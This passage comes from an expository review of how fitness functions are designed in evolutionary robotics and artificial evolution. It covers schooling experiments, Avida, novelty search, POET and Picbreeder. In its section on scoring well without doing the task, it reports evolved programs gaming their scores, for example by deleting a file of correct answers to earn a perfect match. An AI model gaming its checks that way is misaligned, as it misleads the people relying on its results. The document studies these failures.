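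Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, followed up this idea with a task that needed several steps. A Khepera with a simple camera had to cross a black area to switch on a lamp, then drive to the other end of the arena and stay on a grey patch under the lamp. Its score was the share of its 50-second life that it spent on the patch with the lamp on. A robot that went to the patch without first switching on the lamp scored zero, so the task risked the bootstrap problem. Floreano and Urzelai kept this score but changed the genotype to encode rules for adjusting the connection strengths while the robot drove about, rather than the strengths themselves. They argue that robots built this way can solve more complex tasks than robots with fixed connections. If so, some of the limits that people attribute to fitness functions come from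 the networks being evolved.

### How much the designer needs to know

A designer can score the causes of a behaviour or its effects. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, illustrate the difference with walking. Lewis and Fagg, who evolved an early walking robot, first scored its network on the rhythm it produced, so they had to know which rhythms make a robot walk. Scoring the distance covered doesn't require that knowledge and still works if a part wears out, but the robot might crawl instead of walking.

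Floreano and Urzelai say that nobody can derive a fitness function from a description of the behaviour they want. Most people write one from experience, run it, see what goes wrong and revise the function. Floreano and Urzelai still consider this much easier than programming the behaviour directly. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten concluded the opposite from their work with simulated fish.

One of their own robots helps explain their confidence. Its task was to find ping-pong balls and pick them up, although its front sensors were too coarse to tell a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then turned on the spot to face it. The turn swept the object across several sensors, and the combined readings were enough to identify a ball. Few programmers would have thought of this method, even though anyone could have chosen the task.

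*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the field, concentrating on work with real robots. It sorts fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution in advance. The class that requires the most knowledge scores the robot on how well it matches examples of the correct action for each situation. Behavioural scores, which require less, reward particular ways of acting, as all three factors of the Khepera formula do. Methods that make the task harder in stages and methods that set robots against each other require less still. Aggregate fitness requires the least, because it counts only what the robot achieved, regardless of how.

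The most complex behaviours in Nelson and colleagues' survey combined three or four simpler ones. Of the four projects they cite at this level, three used scores that contained relatively little knowledge of the solution. Many projects on simple tasks, such as driving to a target or avoiding objects, used complicated scores that pushed the robots towards a solution the designer already had in mind. This suggests that complex behaviour does not always need a more elaborate score, but four projects are very few, and they differed from the others in much besides their scores.

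According to Nelson and colleagues, the fitness function often limits the quality of a controller for a complex task. Scores rise for many generations and then level off, because the function no longer gives better robots higher scores than worse ones. This explanation is plausible, but progress can also stop for other reasons. The Khepera's speed levelled off at 48 millimetres per second, although a faster robot that kept clear of the walls would still have scored higher. Slow sensor readings limited its speed, so a better fitness function would not have helped.

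The survey found no project that had evolved complex controllers for tasks in general, and left open whether the methods of the previous fifteen years could ever do so. Doncieux and colleagues complained about ad hoc fitness functions seven years later.

### Three attempts at schooling

Schooling allows a closer comparison because several groups tried to evolve it using very different fitness functions. Most began with a 1987 program by Craig Reynolds, in which simulated birds called boids flocked convincingly by following three rules. Each boid moved towards the centre of its neighbours, avoided colliding with them and turned to match their average direction.

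Zaera, Cliff and Bruten gave their simulated fish a harder environment than the boids had, with three dimensions, inertia and drag. They tried rewarding the fish for matching their neighbours' speed or for keeping a certain distance from them. The fish learned to gather and to scatter, but not to school. They complained that nobody studying collective behaviour, in animals or in machines, had used a single numerical measure of schooling. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten did not publish the fitness functions they tried, so a later group could not check how good the attempts had been.

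*Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* (Ward, Gobet and Kendall, 2001) avoided the problem by scoring animals on their energy instead of on schooling. The simulation had 20 prey and 10 predators in a flat world with clumps of food. Each animal gained energy by eating and lost it by moving or colliding, and prey also lost energy when a predator bit them. The computer chose parents from pairs that had mated, favouring pairs with more energy. If staying together protected the prey, schooling should evolve without a term in the fitness function to reward it.

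The prey did move closer together. Over 25 generations, the average distance between them was 122 units, compared with 152 when the computer scattered them at random. But their average distance from food fell even more, from 174 to 121. Animals that all head for the same clumps of food will end up near one another even if they are not schooling.

Ward and colleagues then repeated the experiment without predators. The prey were on average 131 units apart, compared with 122 when predators were present, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many connections in the prey's neural networks did evolve to different strengths without predators. Ward and colleagues concluded that predators were of key importance, and attributed the weak result to their measure, since distance alone cannot distinguish a school from a crowd. Because they did not score schooling, they had not had to decide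 how to recognise it. They may be right about the measure, but then it also cannot establish that the prey schooled.

Other researchers went back to scoring the group directly. In *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi evolved simulated robots to gather and move together towards a light, and developed numerical measures of the resulting formations. In *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System*, Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2002) evolved controllers that let a team of real robots travel in formation. Each project defined its own kind of group movement, so neither fully resolved the complaint about schooling.

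In 2019, Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Evolving flocking in embodied agents based on local and global application of Reynolds' rules*, turned the boids' three rules into a fitness function:

fitness = average over time of (C + S + A) + M

The simulated robots evolved in groups of 5 to 16, and each robot could sense others within 25 centimetres. In their fitness function, C rewards cohesion, S subtracts points for collisions, A rewards alignment (facing the same way), and M rewards the group for moving up to five metres from its starting place.

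Ramos and colleagues first applied the rules as Reynolds had, scoring each robot only against its neighbours. The robots flocked, but groups using the best controller split up in nearly half of the tests. If 16 robots divide into two tight groups of eight that drive off in opposite directions, every robot is still perfectly aligned with its neighbours, so the alignment score A is at its maximum of 1. Giving cohesion or alignment less weight did not stop the groups from breaking up.

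They then scored the swarm as a whole. C became 1 divided by the number of separate groups, and A measured the alignment of all the robots together. The two groups of eight would now get 0.5 for cohesion and 0 for alignment. In a last version, they removed the alignment term altogether. They tested the best controller from each version 400 times:

| What the score rewarded, besides travel and avoiding collisions | Alignment of the whole swarm (1 = all face the same way) | Average number of groups at the end | Share of robots in the main group |
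|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to neighbours and alignment with them | 0.90 | 1.42 | 89% |
| Staying in one group and aligning the whole swarm | 0.97 | 1.19 | 95% |
| Staying in one group only | 0.96 | 1.10 | 98% |

Robots evolved with the simplest score aligned about as well as those evolved with the score that rewarded alignment, and they stayed together slightly better. A robot that turns when its neighbours turn stays within their range, so alignment helps keep the group together. The result for the simplest score is the most convincing of the three. In the middle version, the test of alignment used the same formula as the score, so a good result was less surprising.

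Ramos and colleagues present their work as contradicting the 1996 claim. It does refute the idea that no simple score can produce flocking. Their best score, which anyone could have written in 1996, essentially rewards staying in one group, avoiding collisions and going somewhere. It does not use all of Reynolds' rules.

The 2019 result is a weaker answer to the complaint about effort. Zaera and colleagues had no accepted measure of schooling, but by 2019 roboticists had standard ways to measure alignment and count groups, which Ramos and colleagues built into their score. They also had to discover that a score based on neighbours splits the swarm. Anyone who knew Reynolds' rules could program a flock directly, and other researchers had already done so with as many as 1,000 robots or simulated agents. The task was also easier in 2019, because the robots moved on a flat surface without inertia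 and each had a sensor that reported its direction relative to its neighbours' average direction, which is most of what the alignment rule requires. Nobody knows whether the same score would have worked for the 1996 fish.

Writing the score became easier once people could define a flock precisely. They could do this because a flock is visible and its members' positions and directions are easy to record.

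### Scoring well without doing the task

Ramos and colleagues also came across a mild exploit. Before they added the travel term M, their robots flocked round and round near the starting place. This behaviour met every requirement in the score but would be useless for patrol or search.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many others, contains more extreme cases. Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures along with their controllers, and scored them on their speed over the ground. Some grew into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. In another project, an evolutionary algorithm repaired faulty programs and scored each repair by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file and printed nothing. The missing file and the empty output counted as a match, so the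 candidate received a perfect score.

Each exploit depended on something the experimenters had taken for granted. Sims could stop his creatures from falling by letting them settle on the ground before the trial began, and programmers can protect a file. These repairs are easy when a person can see at a glance that a creature is falling over, but harder when the behaviour is too complex for the experimenter to judge.

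### Missing failures and small networks

Published experiments probably make hand-written scores look more reliable than they are. Nelson and colleagues point out that most attempts that failed to produce a working controller will never have been published. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten were unusual in publishing their failures. Success can also depend on luck. Ramos and colleagues report that only one of ten runs by Baldassarre and colleagues produced flocking. At that rate, a group that did only one run would have had a nine in ten chance of seeing no flocking, and might have blamed its fitness function.

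The lack of published failures also makes it difficult to test whether fitness functions become harder to write as tasks become more complex. Such a test would require a record of how many functions each team tried before one worked. Floreano and Urzelai describe trial and error as normal practice, but papers usually report only the function that succeeded.

The evolved networks were also very small. The controllers evolved by Ramos and colleagues had 17 neurons, several thousand times fewer than a fruit fly has. Khepera's first controller had two neurons besides its sensor inputs. Channon and Damper blame artificial selection for the lack of complex behaviour, but networks this small might be unable to produce it under any form of selection.

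More computing power has relaxed some of these limits in simulation. In one run, Ramos and colleagues tested 100 controllers in each of 6,000 generations, giving each controller 24 trials of five simulated minutes. That is about 137 years of simulated time, compared with 65 hours for the original Khepera run, and they did 30 such runs for each version of the score. Real robots have benefited much less. Floreano and Urzelai estimated that an evolving robot spends about 95% of its time moving its parts and passing signals between them, so a faster computer would barely shorten their experiments.

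## Experiments that reward intermediate steps or drop the target

Faster computers do little to solve the bootstrap problem or deception, because most of the extra trials repeat the same failure. Researchers have mainly tried either adding intermediate steps, so that selection favours partial progress, or removing the goal from the score.

### Easier tasks first

In incremental evolution, a population first evolves on an easy version of a task, and the designer then makes the task harder in stages. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen tried this on prey capture in 1997. Their simulated predator could sense its prey only at close range, so it needed some memory of where the prey had gone. The prey stayed still at first, got a head start in later stages, and then moved faster. Populations that went through these stages evolved more effective and more general hunting than populations that faced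 the hard version from the start. To design the stages, Gomez and Miikkulainen only had to know what makes prey hard to catch, not how to break hunting down into separate skills.

*Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen, 2013) evolved creatures in stages that each taught a different skill. It measured a creature's complexity by the number of distinguishable behaviours it had. The best of Karl Sims's creatures could follow a target, which took perhaps four behaviours. Lessin and colleagues thought that nobody had clearly done better in the 19 years after Sims's work.

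They wrote a syllabus of ten skills, each with its own fitness function. Their creature first learned to move forwards, turn left and turn right. It then learned to turn towards a light and move to it, which brought it roughly level with Sims's best. Next it learned to strike the ground, attack a light by going to it and striking, turn away from a light, and retreat from it. Last, it learned to attack harmless targets and run from dangerous ones.

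New skills can easily damage old ones, so the computer locked each skill once it had evolved. It also multiplied every signal leaving that skill's part of the network by a number between 0 and 1. Later skills could set this number, which let them switch "move forwards" on or off like a single muscle. When two skills conflicted, such as turning left and turning right, only the more active one controlled the body.

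The syllabus did not save Lessin and colleagues from writing difficult fitness functions. For the last skill, they tested each creature with a harmless target and a dangerous one in each of n directions. At first, creatures evolved that always reacted to a light in a given position in the same way, whichever target it was. The final score was

fitness = (f₊ + 2n × f₋) / (2n + 1)

Here f₊ is the average of the better result in each direction and f₋ is the average of the worse result. With four directions, a creature that attacks everything scores 1 with every harmless target and 0 with every dangerous one, so f₊ is 1, f₋ is 0 and its fitness is 1/9, or 0.11. A creature that does the same but runs from the dangerous target in one direction has an f₋ of 0.25 and a fitness of 3/9, or 0.33. A plain average of all the tests would have given them 0.5 and 0.63, a much smaller advantage for telling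 the targets apart.

The finished creature had about twice as many behaviours as its predecessors. Lessin and colleagues thought that a single test of all the skills would be unlikely to work, but they do not report trying one, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the syllabus helped. They see no obvious barrier to adding more skills, but each new one needs a person who can score it and who knows which earlier skills it depends on. Early choices are also hard to undo, because the creature's body segments and joints are permanently fixed by the first skill.

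### The EQU experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) compared evolution with and without rewards for intermediate steps. They used a software world called Avida to evolve digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves. Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Copying introduced random errors, and programs that ran faster could make more copies.

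Programs ran faster if they could perform logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 elsewhere. The programs had only one logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five nands to perform EQU, along with other instructions to move the data around. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

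The reward for a function doubled with each nand it required. NOT requires one, so performing it doubled a program's speed, while performing EQU multiplied the speed by 32. The experimenters set these rewards but did not choose which programs reproduced, so Avida mixes artificial and natural selection.

They varied which functions earned a reward and left everything else the same:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
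|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tried about 21.5 million genotypes each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. Selection still acted on them, because programs could gain by copying themselves faster, and these populations tended to evolve smaller genomes. But selection did not preserve any of the parts that EQU needs, so the parts had to come together by chance, as in the eight-step task with an all-or-nothing score.

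The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, each leaving out a different function or pair of functions. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so no single step was essential. The lower success rate, 34% instead of 46%, could be due to chance. This suggests that the designer of a fitness function can miss some of the steps and need not know their order.

Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population mutation by mutation. The first program to perform EQU was 111 steps from the ancestor. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step immediately before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, another rewarded function, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had the resulting genotype. Yet when Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program could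 no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

Selection can therefore get past mild deception if a helpful mutation follows quickly. But the robot inside the U-shaped wall may need many changes before its score recovers, and each one has to persist in the population until then.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, where the question was whether complex features can evolve at all, but the complaint matters more for fitness functions. In the program they traced, 22 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed also served simpler functions. The experimenters could list those functions because logic is well understood,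 but nobody has a similar list for conversation.

### Selecting for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal are often impossible to identify in advance. Their method, novelty search, favours any behaviour that differs from what earlier agents have done, in case it turns out to be a step. It works like this:

1. Run each agent and record its behaviour in a form that the computer can compare. For a robot in a maze, this can be the place where it stops.
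2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier agents.
3. Give the agent a score equal to its average distance from those k behaviours.
4. Choose the agents with the highest scores as parents, and add any agent whose score is above a set threshold to the archive.
5. Stop if an agent has reached the goal. The goal has no other role.

In symbols, the score of behaviour x is

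ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and dist is whatever measure of difference the designer has chosen.

Suppose k is 3 and many robots have already driven into the closed end of the U-shaped wall. Another robot that stops there, with its nearest neighbours 1, 2 and 3 centimetres away, scores 2. A robot that backs out and stops with its nearest neighbours 30, 35 and 40 centimetres away scores 35, although it is further from the lamp. Its descendants soon crowd the new spot, so scores there fall and selection favours robots that stop somewhere else, until eventually one gets round the wall.

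Lehman and Stanley tested this in two simulated mazes with dead ends that came close to the goal. Their robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. They compared novelty search with a fitness function based on how close the robot finished to the goal, and with parents chosen at random. All three used NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run could use up to 250,000 trials. Later they removed two of the outer walls from the harder maze:

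| Maze | Solved by novelty search | Solved by selecting for closeness to the goal | Solved with random parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting parents by their closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. It did work in the medium maze, but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Novelty search therefore had the bigger advantage in the hard maze, where closeness to the goal was more deceptive.

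Mazes suit novelty search well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a simulated two-legged robot. It had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible and could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. For novelty search, the computer recorded the robot's position every second and compared the whole track with earlier ones. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 at best, while those selected for distance walked 2.88 on average and 6.8 at best.

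In more than 40% of the runs that selected for distance, evolution ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. A two-legged robot can gain distance by falling further forwards, which doesn't lead to walking. Beer and Gallagher had used nearly the same score for their six-legged insect with much less trouble, probably because staying upright is easier on six legs. So whether a fitness function is deceptive can depend on the body being evolved.

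*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally, from experiments with increasingly difficult problems, that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score is as a guide to reaching it. If this is right, it supports the claim that fitness becomes harder to specify as behaviour becomes more complex. But a problem can become more difficult without requiring more complex behaviour. For example, adding dead ends can make a maze more deceptive, while the robot still only has to drive along corridors.

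### What counts as different

The most obvious objection to novelty search is that the designer still has to decide how to compare behaviours. Lehman and Stanley accept this, and write that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", just like a fitness function. For the maze, they compared behaviours by where the robot stopped. This choice was helpful because it ignores the robot's route and records the one thing that matters for reaching the goal.

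They then deliberately made the measure coarser by dividing the hard maze into a grid and treating robots as identical if they stopped in the same square. They tried 24 grids, with 40 runs for each, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. The worst grid had 16 squares and took about 117,000 trials on average, roughly three times as many as the original measure.

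Another measure reduced performance much more. When novelty search compared robots only by how far they finished from the goal, it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot stuck in a dead end and one halfway along the right route can be equally far from the goal, so the search treats them as the same and may miss the useful one. The measure can be imprecise as long as it distinguishes useful steps from dead ends.

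A second objection is that an agent can behave in too many ways for novelty search to try them all. Lehman and Stanley tested this by recording the robot's position 200 times in each run, which gave 400 numbers to compare instead of two. Novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggest this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which produce simple and regular behaviour, and reaches erratic behaviour only later.

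But the maze with missing walls supports the objection. A robot could leave the maze and get a high score by stopping anywhere in the empty space outside, without learning to steer round anything. Lehman and Stanley rightly point out that selecting for closeness to the goal did no better in this maze, but 5 successes in 100 runs is still a poor result. The 400 numbers probably did little harm because they described paths inside a closed maze, where a robot has to learn to avoid walls to get anywhere new.

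Many complex tasks have no such walls to limit what a program can do. In conversation, for example, a program could keep producing new behaviour by outputting different strings of nonsense. Lehman and Stanley expect a similar problem in pattern classification, which has no physics or walls and so would need artificial constraints. They also point out that a robot in a maze could keep finding new places to stop long after these were of interest to anyone. Later researchers have tried using people, and then language models, to judge which new behaviours are interesting.

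Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result with a different evolutionary algorithm. Rewarding novelty alone produced solutions fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact ones. A designer who knows the goal can therefore include closeness to it in the score, as long as the score does not depend on that alone.

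### Evolving the tasks as well

Lehman and Stanley suggested limiting the search with a minimal criterion, a condition that every agent must meet before it can reproduce. They had nature in mind, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce to continue their line. Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley extended this idea in 2017 with minimal criterion co-evolution, in which mazes and the robots that solve them evolve together. A robot can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one robot solves it. The method does not rank the robots or measure how different they are.

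This avoids both the bootstrap problem and the need to choose a novelty measure, provided that the first robots can solve the first mazes. A maze that no robot can solve isn't copied, so the surviving mazes remain solvable. The mazes did become more complex, but the criterion doesn't require this, because easy mazes also meet it.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) combined evolving tasks with ordinary scores. POET starts with a simulated two-legged walker on an easy, flat course. It makes new courses by altering existing ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers unfamiliar ones. Each course has its own walker, which POET trains to get further along it. POET also periodically tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker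 if another does better there.

The replacements matter because a skill developed on one course can help on another. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling with one knee close to the floor. A copy was moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When a descendant of that copy returned to the flat course, it did better than the shuffler. A designer who wanted a good gait on flat ground might not have thought of adding stumps.

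Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on the hardest courses that POET had produced and solved. Direct training failed on many of them. Some walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost points for falling over. Training walkers on a simpler series of courses that led step by step to each hard one also failed to match POET on the most difficult courses.

This comparison favours POET in one respect, because it used only courses that POET had already solved, out of all those it might have invented. The result is good evidence that POET's indirect routes led to solutions that direct training could not find. It is much weaker evidence that POET could solve a hard course chosen by someone else, because POET is not designed to solve any particular course.

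The original system could also vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so it would eventually run out of new problems. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the first version still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. The new version could generate a much wider range of landscapes. It also judged a course's novelty by whether the course changed which walkers did best, so the designer no longer had to compare obstacles by their dimensions. *Enhanced POET* takes nature as its model, where trees created the problem of reaching their leaves, and giraffes and caterpillars solved it in different ways.

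More recent systems use language models for some of the design. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model writes the program for each new environment, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible obstacles. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and others introduced the same year, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own programs. Weaker agents can stay in the archive and become parents, and some of the best agents had ancestors that did worse than their own parents. But the agents' scores still came from existing sets of programming problems, with tests that people had written.

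### Where the designer's knowledge goes

All of these methods need a designer, but the work required to evolve human-level intelligence would differ. For a syllabus, the designer would have to list the skills, decide the order in which to teach them and write a fitness function for each, and would be spared only from having to score everything at once. For rewards like those in Avida, the designer would have to choose a good selection of simpler abilities that share parts with the final one, but the selection could have gaps and wouldn't need to be in order.

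With novelty search, the designer doesn't have to list the abilities to reward, but still needs a way to distinguish new ideas from new nonsense. This takes one line of code for a robot in a maze, but for conversation it may be as hard as scoring intelligence directly.

POET puts most of the designer's knowledge into the program that generates the tasks. This saves the designer work, because a few rules can generate far more courses than a person could design, and nobody has to know which ones will be useful. But the walkers can only learn what some course requires. Courses built from gaps, stumps and rough ground can produce a very good walker, but however many POET generates, none of them rewards learning to talk.

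## Experiments in which people judge fitness

Most people can tell a new idea from new nonsense without being able to say how. If a person watches the agents and chooses the parents, an experimenter can select for a quality like this without defining it. But a person can't judge agents millions of times, as a computer can with a written fitness function.

### Turing's experimenter

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child program to be good, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared the program's structure to hereditary material, changes in the program to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

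Turing hoped that an experimenter could improve machines faster than evolution would. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent judge might notice one sooner. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can also choose a change that is likely to fix it. In most later experiments with human judges, the judges only chose the parents, and the changes were random.

Turing also noticed that a teacher who can only reward or punish conveys little information, at most one bit per reward or punishment. He thought a program would need no more than about a billion bits of storage to play his imitation game well. A judge who had to supply all of them through yes-or-no verdicts, at ten seconds each, would need 317 years without a break. In practice, a program could learn most of what it needs from its surroundings or from books, and Turing also wanted the teacher to give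 it orders in a language.

### The imitation game as a fitness test

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person both claim to be human, and the machine's score is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human.

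This fitness function would take a lot of human time. At five minutes a game, testing 100 programs once in each of 1,000 generations takes about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. One game is also weak evidence of a program's ability. Reliably telling a program that wins half its games from one that wins 40% takes about 200 games with each, or 33 hours in total.

The game would be useless in the first generation. Suppose one program types random letters and another types real words in random order. The second is slightly better, but any interrogator would immediately recognise both as programs, so both score zero. This is the bootstrap problem again. A human judge can avoid it by answering an easier question, such as which program seems more like a person.

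The game can also be a poor guide to ability. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in 2025 with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Without that instruction, it scored 36%. GPT-4o, also without it, scored 21%, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23%. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, but selection on this score would not have favoured it.

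### Breeding by eye

In interactive evolution, the computer displays a small population, a person picks the members they like, and the computer fills the next generation with altered copies of them. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace the idea to *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins's 1986 book on evolution. His program drew branching stick figures, called biomorphs, from a few numerical genes. Dawkins expected to breed figures that looked like trees and was surprised to get ones that looked like insects. In 1991, Karl Sims applied the same method to mathematical formulas that produced images. Viewers could breed striking pictures whose formulas they could not have written or even understood.

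The main problem is fatigue. If a person spends ten seconds on each of 100 agents for 1,000 generations, the judging takes 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, and that would be a small run for a written fitness function. In a 2001 survey of the field, Hideyuki Takagi identified fatigue as the biggest practical difficulty because it usually limited a run to ten or twenty generations. At ten seconds a picture, judging fifteen pictures a generation for twenty generations takes 50 minutes, which is about as much as most people will tolerate. Judges also become less consistent as they tire, which weakens selection.

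### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, dealt with fatigue by spreading the work across many users. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents of the next set, and repeated this until they had a picture they wanted to publish. Anyone else could then continue from that picture. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 pictures over seven years.

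Each picture came from a small neural network that takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the colour at that point. The computer draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel. Picbreeder altered the networks with NEAT, the network-growing method that Lehman and Stanley later used in their maze experiments. *Gifbreeder*, a later system described in *Limbomorphs* (2026), adds time as an input so that users can breed short animations.

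Nearly all the pictures that such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, but Picbreeder's users found butterflies, cars, dolphins and a well-known skull. The skull took 74 generations, so the successive users who bred it looked at only about 1,100 pictures. Its ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which nobody had chosen for looking like a skull.

### The same pictures as targets

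Woolley and Stanley tested whether NEAT could find Picbreeder's pictures again with a written score. They chose six pictures and used each as the target for 20 runs, with Picbreeder's own software and the same kind of network. The score was

fitness = 1 − err²

where err is the average difference between the candidate and the target, measured on the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Each run had 150 pictures per generation, instead of Picbreeder's 15, and up to 30,000 generations. A score above 0.75 counted as a match.

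| Target | Runs that matched it, out of 20 | Average generations to a match | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the new networks (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none | 5 | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none | 90 | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none | 74 | none (57) |

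Runs that failed to find the skull each tried up to 4.5 million pictures, about 4,000 times as many as the users saw. Even the runs that matched the two easiest targets produced networks with several times as many connections as the originals.

Woolley and Stanley first checked that their score could work. When they gave the computer the right network for the simplest picture and let it adjust only the five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They blame the failures on deception. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so selecting for resemblance eliminates them. A more accurate comparison of images would make this worse by penalising those ancestors even more. The score also rewards small local repairs that each enlarge the network, which would explain the extra connections.

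This is good evidence that a precise description of a goal can be a bad guide to reaching it. It is weaker evidence that people are better judges than a formula, because the users had not been trying to reach these pictures. Woolley and Stanley chose the targets afterwards, from thousands of pictures that users had found by chance. They accept that even a person would find it "virtually impossible" to breed the skull again from scratch, and that users who arrived with a fixed goal often found the site frustrating. Those users may be happy with a different picture from the one they wanted, but someone trying to evolve human-level intelligence can't be as flexible about the result.

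Gradient descent could make good use of the target image, although evolution with a single overall score could not. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy the skull image by gradient descent, which works out how to change each connection to reduce the error. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on its original wiring. The copy was practically identical to the original.

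### Two skulls that look the same

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks draw the skull. Each neuron's response can be displayed as a picture, so they could see how each network builds the image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues to the end, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained copy, the layers contain irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the finished picture.

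Because of this difference, changing one connection in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the copy distorts the face. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation "unified" and "factored", because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the copy's organisation "fractured" and "entangled".

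Picbreeder's users judged only the pictures and never saw the networks that produced them, but their choices probably affected the networks too. If small changes to a network usually produce another reasonable face, the user will have several good offspring to choose from, but if they usually produce a mess, the line is likely to end. Human selection could therefore favour networks that change in sensible ways.

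Kumar and colleagues warn that their evidence comes from toy networks, and they do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than ordinary training. They suspect that large AI models are also fractured inside, but their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. They accept that such signs are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the underlying problem could remain.

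*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tested whether the difference matters by repeatedly training both kinds of network to open the skull's mouth and close it again, using only part of the picture. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder network still drew the rest of the face well, while the gradient-trained network had corrupted it. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side, both networks deteriorated badly, so the Picbreeder network's advantage depends on the change suiting its existing organisation. Lehman and Stanley had also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent check.

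In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), who had no part in the earlier work, kept the wiring pattern of a Picbreeder network, reset the strengths of its connections and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical neurons. They also got some of this organisation from an ordinary trained network by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, but only if the network had about the right number of layers. So at least part of Picbreeder's advantage comes from the shape of its networks, which a computer can search for without a human judge.

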